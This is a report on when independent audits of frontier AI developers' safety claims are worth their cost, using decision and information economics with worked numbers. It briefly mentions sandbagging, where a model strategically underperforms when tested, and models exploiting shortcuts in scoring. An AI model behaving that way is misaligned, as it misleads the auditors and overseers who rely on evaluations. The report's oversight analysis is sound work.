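# When third-party audits of frontier AI safety claims are worth running, and how auditor accuracy affects their value

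## What does an audit of an AI safety claim check, and how can it be wrong?

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system, safeguard or company practice meets a stated level of safety or security. An audit is a check of that claim by a qualified party who is independent of the developer and uses information that isn't public. This report covers claims by developers of frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

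Developers make these claims in system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. A system card accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers the model's capabilities and tests of its safeguards, honesty and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). A safety framework is a company's standing policy for keeping the risks of building and releasing such systems acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published one by May 2025. Risk reports are newer. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, covering its safeguards and all its models, including those it runs only internally, and giving an overall rating for each catastrophic risk.

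One rating from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) will serve as the example. Anthropic considered the risk that AI models could automate research and development (R&D) and speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between nations or, if the models had dangerous goals of their own, to cause catastrophe directly. It rated this risk "very low" on the grounds that Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to fully automate R&D.

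The evidence for this was thinner than the rating suggests. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes it in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that no participant thought so, after going back to five who had at first answered otherwise.

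### Why readers cannot check the claim themselves

Nobody outside the company could have tested that statement from the published text. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results of its internal monitoring. In the correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026), summarising its original review, wrote that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

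Developers have good reasons for some of the secrecy. They withhold details that could help someone use a model to build a chemical or biological weapon, and they keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret because the weights are worth stealing. For a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted text that the public does not see. Homewood and colleagues say that even within a company, board members, senior managers and staff on unrelated projects may not know whether the company keeps to its framework.

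Publishing all the evidence would not solve the problem, because interpreting it takes expertise. METR doubted the survey partly because its own controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had shown how badly people judge that effect on their own work. Even METR lacked the expertise to look deeply into whether automation of AI research gives early warning of automation in fields such as biology or cybersecurity.

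### Evaluations, compliance reviews and audits

Outsiders already check parts of what developers claim, but people often use the names for these checks interchangeably. An evaluation is a test or measurement, usually of a model. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering), along with a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. An evaluator can use these to estimate how long a software task the model can complete, but testing the model can't show whether OpenAI follows its own release rules.

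A compliance review compares a company's conduct with its own safety framework, using sources that may include internal reports, staff interviews and the company's code. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough to control the risk. The distinction matters because a company can comply perfectly with a weak framework. Homewood and colleagues also avoid the word "audit" for their proposal because, in their view, audits tend to follow more formal procedures and give more assurance.

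Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Verification here means confirming that a specific statement is true. The audit mainly examines the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can mislead readers about the rest. An auditor may find the flagship product well controlled while customers or staff use a riskier variant. The Next Web reported a case of this general kind in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A check of only the public product's filters would not have covered those chats. The developer may also relax a filter after the auditor leaves, or protect its public interface well but its stored model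 weights badly.

The terminology is not settled. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) used "third-party assessments" to mean evaluations of models. Six months later, the glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defined an assessment as a broader judgment that may also draw on documents and interviews.

### Four levels of assurance

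How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access and time. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and each higher level adds to the access granted at the one below.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an interface; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Capabilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
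| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial view of the internals of key systems; training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models; any process or decision; internal messages on safety and security | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties |
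| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The main difference between the levels is whether an auditor can catch fraud as well as error. At the two lower levels, an auditor can catch honest mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to catch a company that is set on deceiving it. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. METR's review of the R&D claim looks like AAL-1 work by these criteria, although METR did not label it that way. The review took about seven weeks from the first shared document to the final draft, and METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees.

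In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Access has widened since then. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI announced agreements in November 2026 to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, as each assessment requires.

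That resembles AAL-2 or better on the technical side but falls short of AAL-3 on the organisational side. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Kumari reported the same month, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much safety testing stays inside the companies.

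### The parties and the order of moves

Four parties matter to the value of an audit. The developer makes the claim and the auditor checks it. The commissioner orders the audit and may be the developer itself, a government, an insurer or a customer. The public benefits or suffers depending on whether the system is safe. Anthropic in effect commissioned METR's review, and it kept a right to veto publication but did not use it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body of the company, can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports, though The Next Web noted that it had not yet done so.

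In simplified form the parties move in this order:

1. The developer makes a safety claim. The prior, *p*, is the probability, before any audit, that the claim is false.
2. The commissioner decides whether to order an audit. One audit costs society *c*, which includes the time of the developer's staff as well as the auditor's fee.
3. The auditor sends a signal, either flagging the claim as false or clearing it.
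4. The developer, or a government with the power to stop it, decides on release. A developer that releases the system on the strength of the claim earns a private gain, *G*.
5. If the system is safe, society gains a benefit, *B*. If it is unsafe, society loses *H*, the harm.

*G* and *B* are separate because a developer's profit and the benefit to everyone else may not rise and fall together. *H* is the loss to society, whether or not anyone pays compensation for it.

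Real audits often don't fit this list neatly. Opus 4.6 had been public for months when METR finished its audit, so the result could inform only decisions about whether to keep the model in use and how to judge later models. The delay did provide more evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own test results and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would likely have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

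The remaining quantity is collectable assets, *W*, the most that courts and regulators can take from the developer. Under limited liability, people whom a company harms can claim against its assets but usually not against its shareholders' personal assets, and a statute may cap fines or damages at a lower figure. *W* may therefore be far smaller than *H*. Insurance can pay victims more than the company owns, but Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether.

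### Two kinds of error

An auditor can be wrong by clearing a false claim or flagging a true one. The detection rate, *s*, is the probability that the auditor flags a false claim. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the probability that the auditor flags a true claim.

| | The claim is false | The claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor flags it** | Correct detection: *s* | False alarm: *f* |
| **Auditor clears it** | Missed false claim: 1 − *s* | Correct clearance: 1 − *f* |

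Accuracy is *s* − *f*. A perfect auditor scores 1. An auditor who flags every claim catches all the false ones but scores 0, because they also flag all the true ones. Each column of the table sums to 1, and neither depends on *p*. The chance that a flagged claim is false, however, depends on *p*.

An auditor checking a claim that a model lacks some dangerous capability can miss that the claim is false if the tests draw out too little of the model's ability. OpenAI cites cyberattack exercises by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still climbing at the top of that range. An auditor who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have understated the danger. Sandbagging, in which a model strategically underperforms when tested, has the same effect.

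False alarms about a model's capabilities come from scores that are too high. A model may find a shortcut in the scoring, or its training data may have contained the answers. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts. False alarms about a safeguard can come from testers who attack it with far more resources than any real attacker would have.

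Both rates also depend on which statement the auditor is checking. METR accepted that the risk from automated R&D was very low but rejected the argument offered for it, so in the same review it cleared "the risk is very low" and flagged "our report shows that the risk is very low". "Very low" is also not defined by a number. The lowest probability Anthropic's staff could choose was "below 50%", and METR recommended adding an option below 1%. The detection rate *s* also varies with the type of problem. At AAL-1, it may be respectable for an honest mistake, such as the miscounted answer, and close to zero for a training run that the developer has chosen to hide.

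## When is the information from an audit worth its cost?

An audit is worth paying for only if one of its possible results would change a decision. Doctors apply the same rule to medical tests. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for clinicians, describes a patient with typical angina, whose chance of coronary artery disease is 90% before any test. An abnormal result on an exercise test raises that chance to 98%, and a normal result lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at well below 76%, so they would treat this patient after either result, and the test has no value to them even though it is informative.

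The same reasoning puts a price on an audit. Take one decision, whether to release a system or hold it back, and suppose that the developer would make the same safety claim whether or not anyone planned to check it. (Developers may also behave differently because audits exist, but that is a separate source of value.)

### The choice without an audit

Release gains *B* if the claim is true and loses *H* if it is false, so its expected value is

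(1 − *p*)·*B* − *p*·*H*

Holding the system back gains and loses nothing, so its value is zero. The two options are equally good when *p* equals

*p*∗ = *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Below this threshold the best choice without an audit is to release, and above it the best choice is to hold.

The running example uses *B* = 100, *H* = 1,000 and *c* = 5, which could be in millions of dollars. These figures are made up; the important part is that a bad release loses ten times what a good one gains. The threshold *p*∗ is 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. A system that is 85% likely to be safe should not be released, because the expected loss of 150 (15% of 1,000) exceeds the expected gain of 85 (85% of 100).

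Two auditors are available. The accurate one flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones (*s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1). The weak one flags 50% of false claims and 30% of true ones (*s* = 0.5, *f* = 0.3).

### What the audit adds

Start with a claim below the threshold, where the default is release. If the auditor clears the claim, the system goes out as it would have anyway. The audit changes something only when the auditor flags the claim and the commissioner holds the system back. With probability *p*·*s* the claim was false, and society avoids the harm *H*. With probability (1 − *p*)·*f* the claim was true, and society loses the benefit *B* for no reason. The value of the audit before its cost is therefore

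*p*·*s*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*B*

Above the threshold the default is to hold, and now only a clearance changes anything. With probability (1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*) the auditor clears a true claim and society gains *B*. With probability *p*·(1 − *s*) the auditor clears a false one and society suffers *H*. The value becomes

(1 − *p*)·(1 − *f*)·*B* − *p*·(1 − *s*)·*H*

Suppose the claim has a 5% chance of being false, so the default is release. The accurate auditor prevents an expected harm of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 and gives up an expected benefit of 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.5. The audit is therefore worth 30.5 before its cost and 25.5 after. The weak auditor prevents an expected harm of 25 but gives up an expected benefit of 28.5, so its audit is worth −3.5 even before its cost.

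A commissioner who understands the numbers would ignore the weak audit's flag and release the system. Before its fee, the audit would then be worth zero rather than −3.5, and the 5 spent on it would be wasted.

By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a flag from the weak auditor raises the chance that the claim is false from 5% to 8.1%. That is still below the 9.1% threshold, so the commissioner should ignore the flag. A flag from the accurate auditor raises the chance to 29.6%, well above the threshold.

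The term for false alarms is easy to leave out. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents, acknowledges that its model omits it and that scoring only missed faults will always favour more auditing. Without this term, the weak auditor would appear to be worth 25 at a prior of 5%, five times the fee.

Whether false alarms or misses matter more depends on what the commissioner would do without an audit. At *p* = 5%, where the default is to release, cutting the false-alarm rate by one percentage point adds 0.95 to the value of an audit, while raising the detection rate by one point adds only 0.5. At *p* = 20%, where the default is to hold, the same changes add 0.8 and 2. So a commissioner inclined to release should care more about false alarms, and one inclined to hold should care more about misses, which is probably the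 reverse of most people's intuition. This is because the first needs a flag credible enough to act on, and the second needs a credible clearance.

### The range in which an audit pays

Setting each value equal to the cost *c* and solving for *p* gives the range of priors in which the audit repays its cost. The lower end is

(*f*·*B* + *c*) / (*s*·*H* + *f*·*B*)

and the upper end is

((1 − *f*)·*B* − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)·*B* + (1 − *s*)·*H*)

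The commissioner should skip the audit if the probability that the claim is false lies outside this range, releasing the model if the probability is below the lower end and withholding it if the probability is above the upper end.

| | Accurate auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate *s*, false-alarm rate *f* | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3 |
| Lowest prior at which the audit repays 5 | 1.9% | 6.6% |
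| Highest prior at which the audit repays 5 | 29.3% | 11.4% |
| Value before cost at *p* = 5% | 30.5 | 0 |
| Value before cost at *p* = 9.1% (the threshold) | 63.6 | 18.2 |
| Value before cost at *p* = 20% | 32 | 0 |

These formulas come from medicine. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold and advised doctors to test only when the chance of disease lies between them. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* writes these thresholds in the same form as the formulas above, with the harm of treating a healthy patient in place of *B* and the benefit of treating a sick one in place of *H*. Doctors can put numbers to these terms. For example, *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* computed both thresholds for rural Burkina Faso from the test's measured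 accuracy and price and the burdens of disease and treatment, then compared them with the chance that a feverish patient of a given age, in a given season, had malaria.

Between the two ends, the value of an audit climbs in a straight line to a peak at *p*∗ and then falls in another straight line. The peak is where the decision is closest, so a small push either way can tip it. Putting *p* = *B*/(*B* + *H*) into either value formula gives the height of the peak:

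(*s* − *f*)·*B*·*H* / (*B* + *H*)

If this number is no greater than *c*, the audit isn't worth its cost at any prior. In the example, *B*·*H*/(*B* + *H*) is 90.9, so an auditor who charges 5 needs an accuracy, *s* − *f*, above 0.055. This minimum is low, and an auditor who exceeds it may still not be worth hiring. The weak auditor has an accuracy of 0.2, nearly four times the minimum, but is still useless for a claim with a 5% chance of being false.

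The formula for the peak also limits the value of any audit to less than *B*, because *B*·*H*/(*B* + *H*) is smaller than *B* however large *H* is. A commissioner who can hold the system back and lose only the benefit can already avoid the harm completely, so an audit can only add a way to get some of the benefit safely.

### Ranking auditors when the stakes are in dispute

People who disagree about *B*, *H* and *p* can still agree on which auditor is better under conditions that the statistician David Blackwell worked out in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He began with a definition that he credited to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An "experiment" is any source of evidence that gives each result with a fixed probability in each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using the first can match any pattern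 of expected losses open to a person using the second.

Blackwell compared this with a second relation, which concerns the evidence alone. It holds when someone who sees only the result of the first experiment can imitate the second by adding random noise. He proved that the first experiment is then always more informative. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as a claim that is either true or false. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a proof for any number of outcomes. In the terms of modern economics, *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) says that one experiment has a higher value in all decision problems exactly when the other is a "garbling" of it.

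The two auditors in the example fit this pattern. Suppose a careless clerk relays the accurate auditor's findings to the public. The clerk passes on a flag 56% of the time and otherwise reports a clearance, and changes a clearance to a flag 27% of the time. The clerk then flags 50% of false claims and 30% of true ones, the same rates as the weak auditor. Nobody could do better with the clerk's reports than with the originals, so the accurate auditor is at least as useful as the weak one for every *p*, *B* and *H*.

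Blackwell's 1951 paper includes a simple test that can compare auditors who either flag or clear a claim. The test starts from even odds that the claim is false and calculates the probability that it is false after a flag and after a clearance. One auditor is more informative than another if the range between its two probabilities contains the other's range. The accurate auditor's range is 18% to 89% and the weak auditor's is 42% to 62.5%, so the accurate auditor is more informative.

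Often neither pair encloses the other. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) points out that many pairs of experiments can't be ranked by Blackwell's criterion. For example, a strict auditor might flag 95% of false claims and 40% of true ones, while a lenient auditor flags 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones. Both have an accuracy of 0.55. At *p* = 5%, the strict auditor is worth 9.5 and the lenient one 25.25. At *p* = 20%, the strict auditor is worth 38 and the lenient one nothing, because the lenient auditor misses too many false claims (40%) for a clearance to justify release.

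Accuracy therefore determines which auditor is better only at the threshold. Elsewhere, the comparison depends on each auditor's two error rates and on which decision the commissioner would make without an audit. Blackwell's ordering also leaves out price, so the higher-ranked auditor may not be the best value for money.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Half an audit may be worth less than half as much as a whole one, although it could be worth more if auditors find the obvious problems first. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under fairly ordinary conditions, the first small amount of information is worth nothing. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate the theorem and examine when it fails.

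Think of the depth of an audit as a dial. At zero, the auditor's signal has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. The original theorem assumes a finite number of possible states and signals, and it has two main conditions:

1. As the dial approaches zero, the best action after each signal approaches the same action, the one that the commissioner would take with no information.
2. The probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as the dial moves away from zero (in mathematical terms, it is differentiable there).

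Under these conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when starting from no information. If the marginal cost at that point is positive, a small enough amount of information costs more than it is worth.

This is because making the audit slightly more informative only shifts probability from one signal to another. By the first condition, the commissioner does almost the same thing after both signals, so the shift makes almost no difference to the expected payoff. Information starts to be worth its cost only once it is strong enough to make the commissioner act differently after different signals.

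The effect is stronger in the running example. If the false-alarm rate is fixed at 30%, an auditor with a detection rate of 30% provides no information, because it flags true and false claims equally often. At *p* = 5%, the audit has no value until the detection rate reaches 57%, and it covers its cost only from 67%. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains why better detection initially adds no value. When there are only a few possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, so evidence that leaves the commissioner's belief within the same range doesn't change the decision.

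Chade and Schlee note that buyers therefore do not buy small quantities of information, and that a small rise in price can make them stop buying altogether. Keppo, Moscarini and Smith find the same in *The Demand for Information* (2005), where they measure information by the number of independent observations. In their model, the value of each extra observation starts at zero, rises to a peak, and then falls. People who buy any information spend at least 2.5% of the payoff at stake on average. A cheap, shallow audit may therefore be a worse purchase for a commissioner than either a thorough audit or none.

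The theorem has two exceptions that matter here. The first is when the commissioner is exactly undecided, at *p* = *p*∗. The audit is then worth 90.9 × (*s* − *f*), so even the smallest improvement in accuracy adds value. Chade and Schlee construct such an example, but *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) notes that exact indifference should be rare in real life.

The second exception is evidence that is rare but conclusive. Chade and Schlee describe a signal that never occurs in one state and occurs with a small probability in the other. However small that probability is, anyone who sees the signal knows which state is true, so the first condition fails. An auditor who flags a claim only on documentary proof that it is false would come close to this. Such an auditor has *f* = 0, and at *p* = 5% the audit is worth 50 × *s*, so it breaks even at a detection rate of 10%. An auditor with that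 detection rate has an accuracy of 0.1, half that of the weak auditor, whose audit is worth nothing at the same prior.

Whitmeyer generalizes this result. If the amount of information is measured by how far it moves beliefs on average, and the buyer can choose the most useful signal of each size, the first unit of information always has positive value. If an adversary chooses the signal instead, the first unit is almost always worthless. Chade and Schlee had shown that changing the units of measurement alone cannot remove the Radner–Stiglitz problem. Whitmeyer's result is consistent with theirs because his buyer can also change what kind of evidence to collect.

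A commissioner with a small budget should therefore spend it looking for decisive evidence, and should be wary if the developer decides where the auditor looks. Even then, a small audit's gross value may not cover fixed costs such as setting up secure access.

### When nobody knows the prior

All of these calculations take *p* as given. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes the way doctors assign probabilities as largely guesswork, even though they see many similar patients. For AI safety claims, there is much less evidence for estimating *p*.

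Past audits would take a long time to show how common false claims are. If an auditor's error rates are known, the share of claims it flags can be used to estimate the share that are false. At *p* = 5%, the weak auditor flags 31% of claims, compared with 30% if every claim were true. Telling those two figures apart with 95% confidence would take roughly 8,000 audits. For the accurate auditor, the figures are 13.5% and 10%, and it would take about 370 audits. Even that would be about 31 audits for each of the twelve companies that Homewood and colleagues counted. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) ranks experiments by how well they serve someone who has only a set of possible priors and uses the results to narrow it. The two auditors tie by that criterion, but it is of little use to anyone who can't wait for thousands of results.

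The commissioner only needs to know that *p* lies in the range where the audit is worth its cost, and better accuracy widens that range. Someone who is confident that the chance of a false claim is between 2% and 20% can order the accurate audit, which is worth its cost at every value in between. The weak audit is worth its cost only between 6.6% and 11.4%, so a commissioner would need an unrealistically precise estimate to know whether to order it.

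A cautious commissioner might judge each option by its worst case over the plausible priors. With *p* anywhere from 2% to 20%, release without an audit could have an expected value as low as −120, so this commissioner would hold. With the accurate audit, releasing on a clearance has an expected value of at least 32 across that range. The weak auditor still adds nothing. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves more generally that, for similar decision-makers with a set of priors instead of one, an experiment that is more informative in Blackwell's sense is still at least as valuable as a less informative one.

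The error rates may also depend on *p*. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that a test can be less sensitive early in a disease, when there are few other signs of it. Audits may have a similar problem. If a careful developer makes a false claim, the fault is likely to be subtle, and an auditor who detects 80% of obvious faults may detect far fewer subtle ones. At *p* = 5%, with false alarms still at 10%, the accurate audit would still break even if its detection rate fell to 29%.

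### More than one decision

There are options besides release and hold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the variety of possible release strategies as one reason decisions about frontier AI are difficult. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators dissatisfied with a system's test results could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training.

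Adding a middle option can make a weak audit worth its cost. Suppose a restricted release, to a small number of vetted customers, would gain 60 if the system is safe and lose 200 if it is not. Restricted release is now the best choice for *p* between about 4.8% and 23.1%, with full release best below that range and holding best above it. At *p* = 5%, the commissioner would choose restricted release without an audit. A clearance from the weak auditor lowers the chance of a false claim to 3.6%, which is low enough to justify full release. The weak audit is now worth 6.6, slightly more than it costs. The accurate audit falls slightly in value, from 30.5 to 28.5, because the commissioner now has a better option without an audit.

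Two successive audits may change a decision that neither result would change alone. Suppose a government body has already tested the system, at no charge to the commissioner, and its test is as accurate as the weak auditor's. If the test flags the claim, *p* rises from 5% to 8.1%, which is high enough for a second weak audit to be worth its cost. The commissioner would order that audit 31% of the time, at an average cost of 1.55, for an average gain of 3.95. If the commissioner also had to pay 5 for the first test, the two together would lose money.

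This works only if the two auditors make independent mistakes. An auditor who reads the same documents as the government testers and repeats their errors adds nothing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites an analysis in which a second check that duplicates the first one's misses and causes any friction raises the error rate among the items let through.

Early information can make a decision worse by discouraging further checks. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who gets a free signal, decides how much further checking to pay for, and then acts. They had AI advice in mind, but the mathematics applies to any free signal. With two possible states, the signal never lowers the average quality of the final decision, leaving aside what the person spends on checking. With three states it can, because the signal may be just convincing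 enough to stop further checks that would have been useful. An AI system might be safe, open to misuse, or prone to act against its developer's wishes, so an audit that reassured people about misuse could lead them to skip a test for another problem.

An audit that arrives after release, as METR's review of Anthropic's claim did, can still inform later decisions, so counting only its effect on the release decision would understate its value.

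### How large is the harm, and will anyone act?

The ratio of *H* to *B* sets the threshold, and reasonable people's estimates of *H* could differ by a factor of ten. Medicine has a milder version of this problem. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no consensus on how to determine the threshold for treatment.

Greater potential harm can make an audit less valuable. Suppose *H* is 10,000 instead of 1,000, with everything else unchanged. The threshold drops to just under 1%, so at *p* = 5% the default is now to hold. A clearance from the accurate auditor lowers the chance of a false claim to about 1.2%, still above the threshold. The commissioner therefore holds whatever the auditor reports, and the audit's value falls from 30.5 to zero. The audit would have value again if the auditor caught 84% of false claims instead of 80%. When the possible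 harm is very large, clearance from a moderately accurate auditor can't justify release, and a small gain in accuracy may determine whether the audit is useful at all.

Because *H* is a single figure, the formulas also treat a near-certain moderate loss and a remote chance of a ruinous one as equal if their averages are equal. Someone who puts avoiding ruin above almost everything else can approximate that preference by entering a larger *H*, but people could still disagree about how much larger it should be.

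Finally, an audit has value only if somebody acts on the result. Below the threshold, if only some flags lead to a hold, the audit's value shrinks in proportion while its cost stays the same. At *p* = 5%, the accurate audit breaks even when people act on about one flag in six. If the developer will go ahead with the release regardless of the findings, and nobody can stop it, the audit has no value for this decision. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that many of their recommendations on auditing depend on, or at least benefit from, institutions outside auditing, including clear liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

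Conversely, an audit backed by the power to block a release may get credit for gains that the power alone would achieve. Suppose that *p* is 20% and that a developer, who would pay for only part of the harm, is going to release the system anyway. A government orders the accurate audit and enforces a hold if the auditor flags the claim. Society gains 152 compared with letting the release go ahead. But blocking the release without an audit would have gained 120, so the information is worth the remaining 32.

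## Can audits deter false claims when a developer cannot pay for the harm?

The analysis so far has valued audits only for the information they give the commissioner, assuming that developers make the same claims whether or not anyone checks them. But a developer that expects an audit may drop a false claim or do the work needed to make it true. Fines and lawsuits are meant to have the same effect, but they work badly when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

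### Liability beyond what a developer owns

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines a judgment-proof injurer, in the context of frontier AI, as one that lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in papers from 1984 and 1986. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) restates his argument that parties that can't pay for all the damage they cause will disregard any liability beyond their assets.

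Suppose a harm would cost society 1,000, as in the running example, and courts could collect at most 300 from the developer (*W* = 300). A precaution costs 20 and lowers the chance of the harm by 5 percentage points. It is worth 50 to society (5% of 1,000) but saves the developer only 15 (5% of 300), so a developer that considers only its own money won't take it. It would do so only if courts could collect at least 400.

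The decision to release has the same problem. If the developer earns a private gain *G* of 100 from release, it profits on average whenever the chance of harm is below 33%, but society benefits on average only when that chance is below 9.1%. At 20%, for example, release brings the developer an average gain of 40 and society an average loss of 120.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that for firms with considerable assets, the limit on what they can pay matters only in large catastrophes. Many frontier safety claims are about such catastrophes, so the limit still matters here. According to the same paper, empirical studies of liability for environmental damage find strong signs of the judgment-proof effect, which suggests that firms respond to the limit.

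The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets a statutory cap on liability for nuclear accidents in the United States, equal to the most insurance that the industry can obtain. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that this cap on payments does not limit the harm an accident can cause.

Making it easier to sue doesn't remove the problem either. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It warns that a single failure could do more damage than any victim, deployer or insurer could absorb. If that is right, strict liability would help victims win their cases, but there still wouldn't be enough money to pay them, and the developer would still ignore the part of the harm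 it couldn't pay for.

### What economists suggest instead

In 1984, Shavell gave an injurer's inability to pay as one reason to regulate safety in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. Chen and Hua reach a similar conclusion about AI in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*. In their model, charging developers more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, which they can afford, can raise welfare. But no liability rule is fully efficient for research aimed at reducing extreme risks, and Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting those risks can do better.

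Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to modelling an audit with limited liability. In their model, a developer can first release an algorithm to a limited group of users. Everybody sees the results, and a regulator then permits or forbids general release. To represent limited liability, they cap a developer's taxes in each period at its sales in that period. Taxes charged after the damage is known then fail in both periods, because the developer ignores damage above the cap. Taxes set in advance give the best outcome in the second period but not in the first. Mandatory testing followed by approval still works, because a ban on release stops a developer however little money it has.

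In their model, though, the test result is public and the developer can't falsify it. The result leaves some uncertainty about the harm, but the model has no auditor who might miss a false claim or flag a true one. METR faced a much harder task with Anthropic's survey.

Full liability may not be the right goal even when someone could pay for the harm. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. Staged release gives the bank access to an AI model before the attacker, and the bank's liability for breaches determines how much effort it puts into finding and repairing flaws during that time.

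Raising the bank's liability makes it search harder, but the attacker expects repairs and hurries. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the reduction in expected harm, so partial liability can be best even with a head start. The best level of liability never falls as the head start gets longer, and in the main case Gans studies, full liability is best once the head start is long enough. But delaying wider access has a cost, which can favour a shorter head start with partial liability. Depending on these costs, the best policy is to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once.

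This result shows that the timing of access and the size of the penalty should be chosen together. It doesn't transfer directly to a developer's safety claims, because the liable party is a user of AI defending itself, but audits and penalties should also be chosen together.

### How often audits must happen

No published model written for frontier AI seems to include both an auditor who makes mistakes and a developer that can't pay for the harm. But the condition for deterrence is short enough to derive directly.

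Take a developer that knows its claim is false. If it drops the claim, it can't release the system and earns nothing. If it makes the claim, the commissioner audits with probability *a*, and the auditor flags the claim with probability *s*. A flag blocks the release and costs the developer a fine of *W*, which is everything it can pay. If there is no flag, the developer earns *G*. Its expected payoff from the false claim is

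(1 − *a*·*s*)·*G* − *a*·*s*·*W*

The claim stops being profitable when

*a* ≥ *G* / (*s*·(*G* + *W*))

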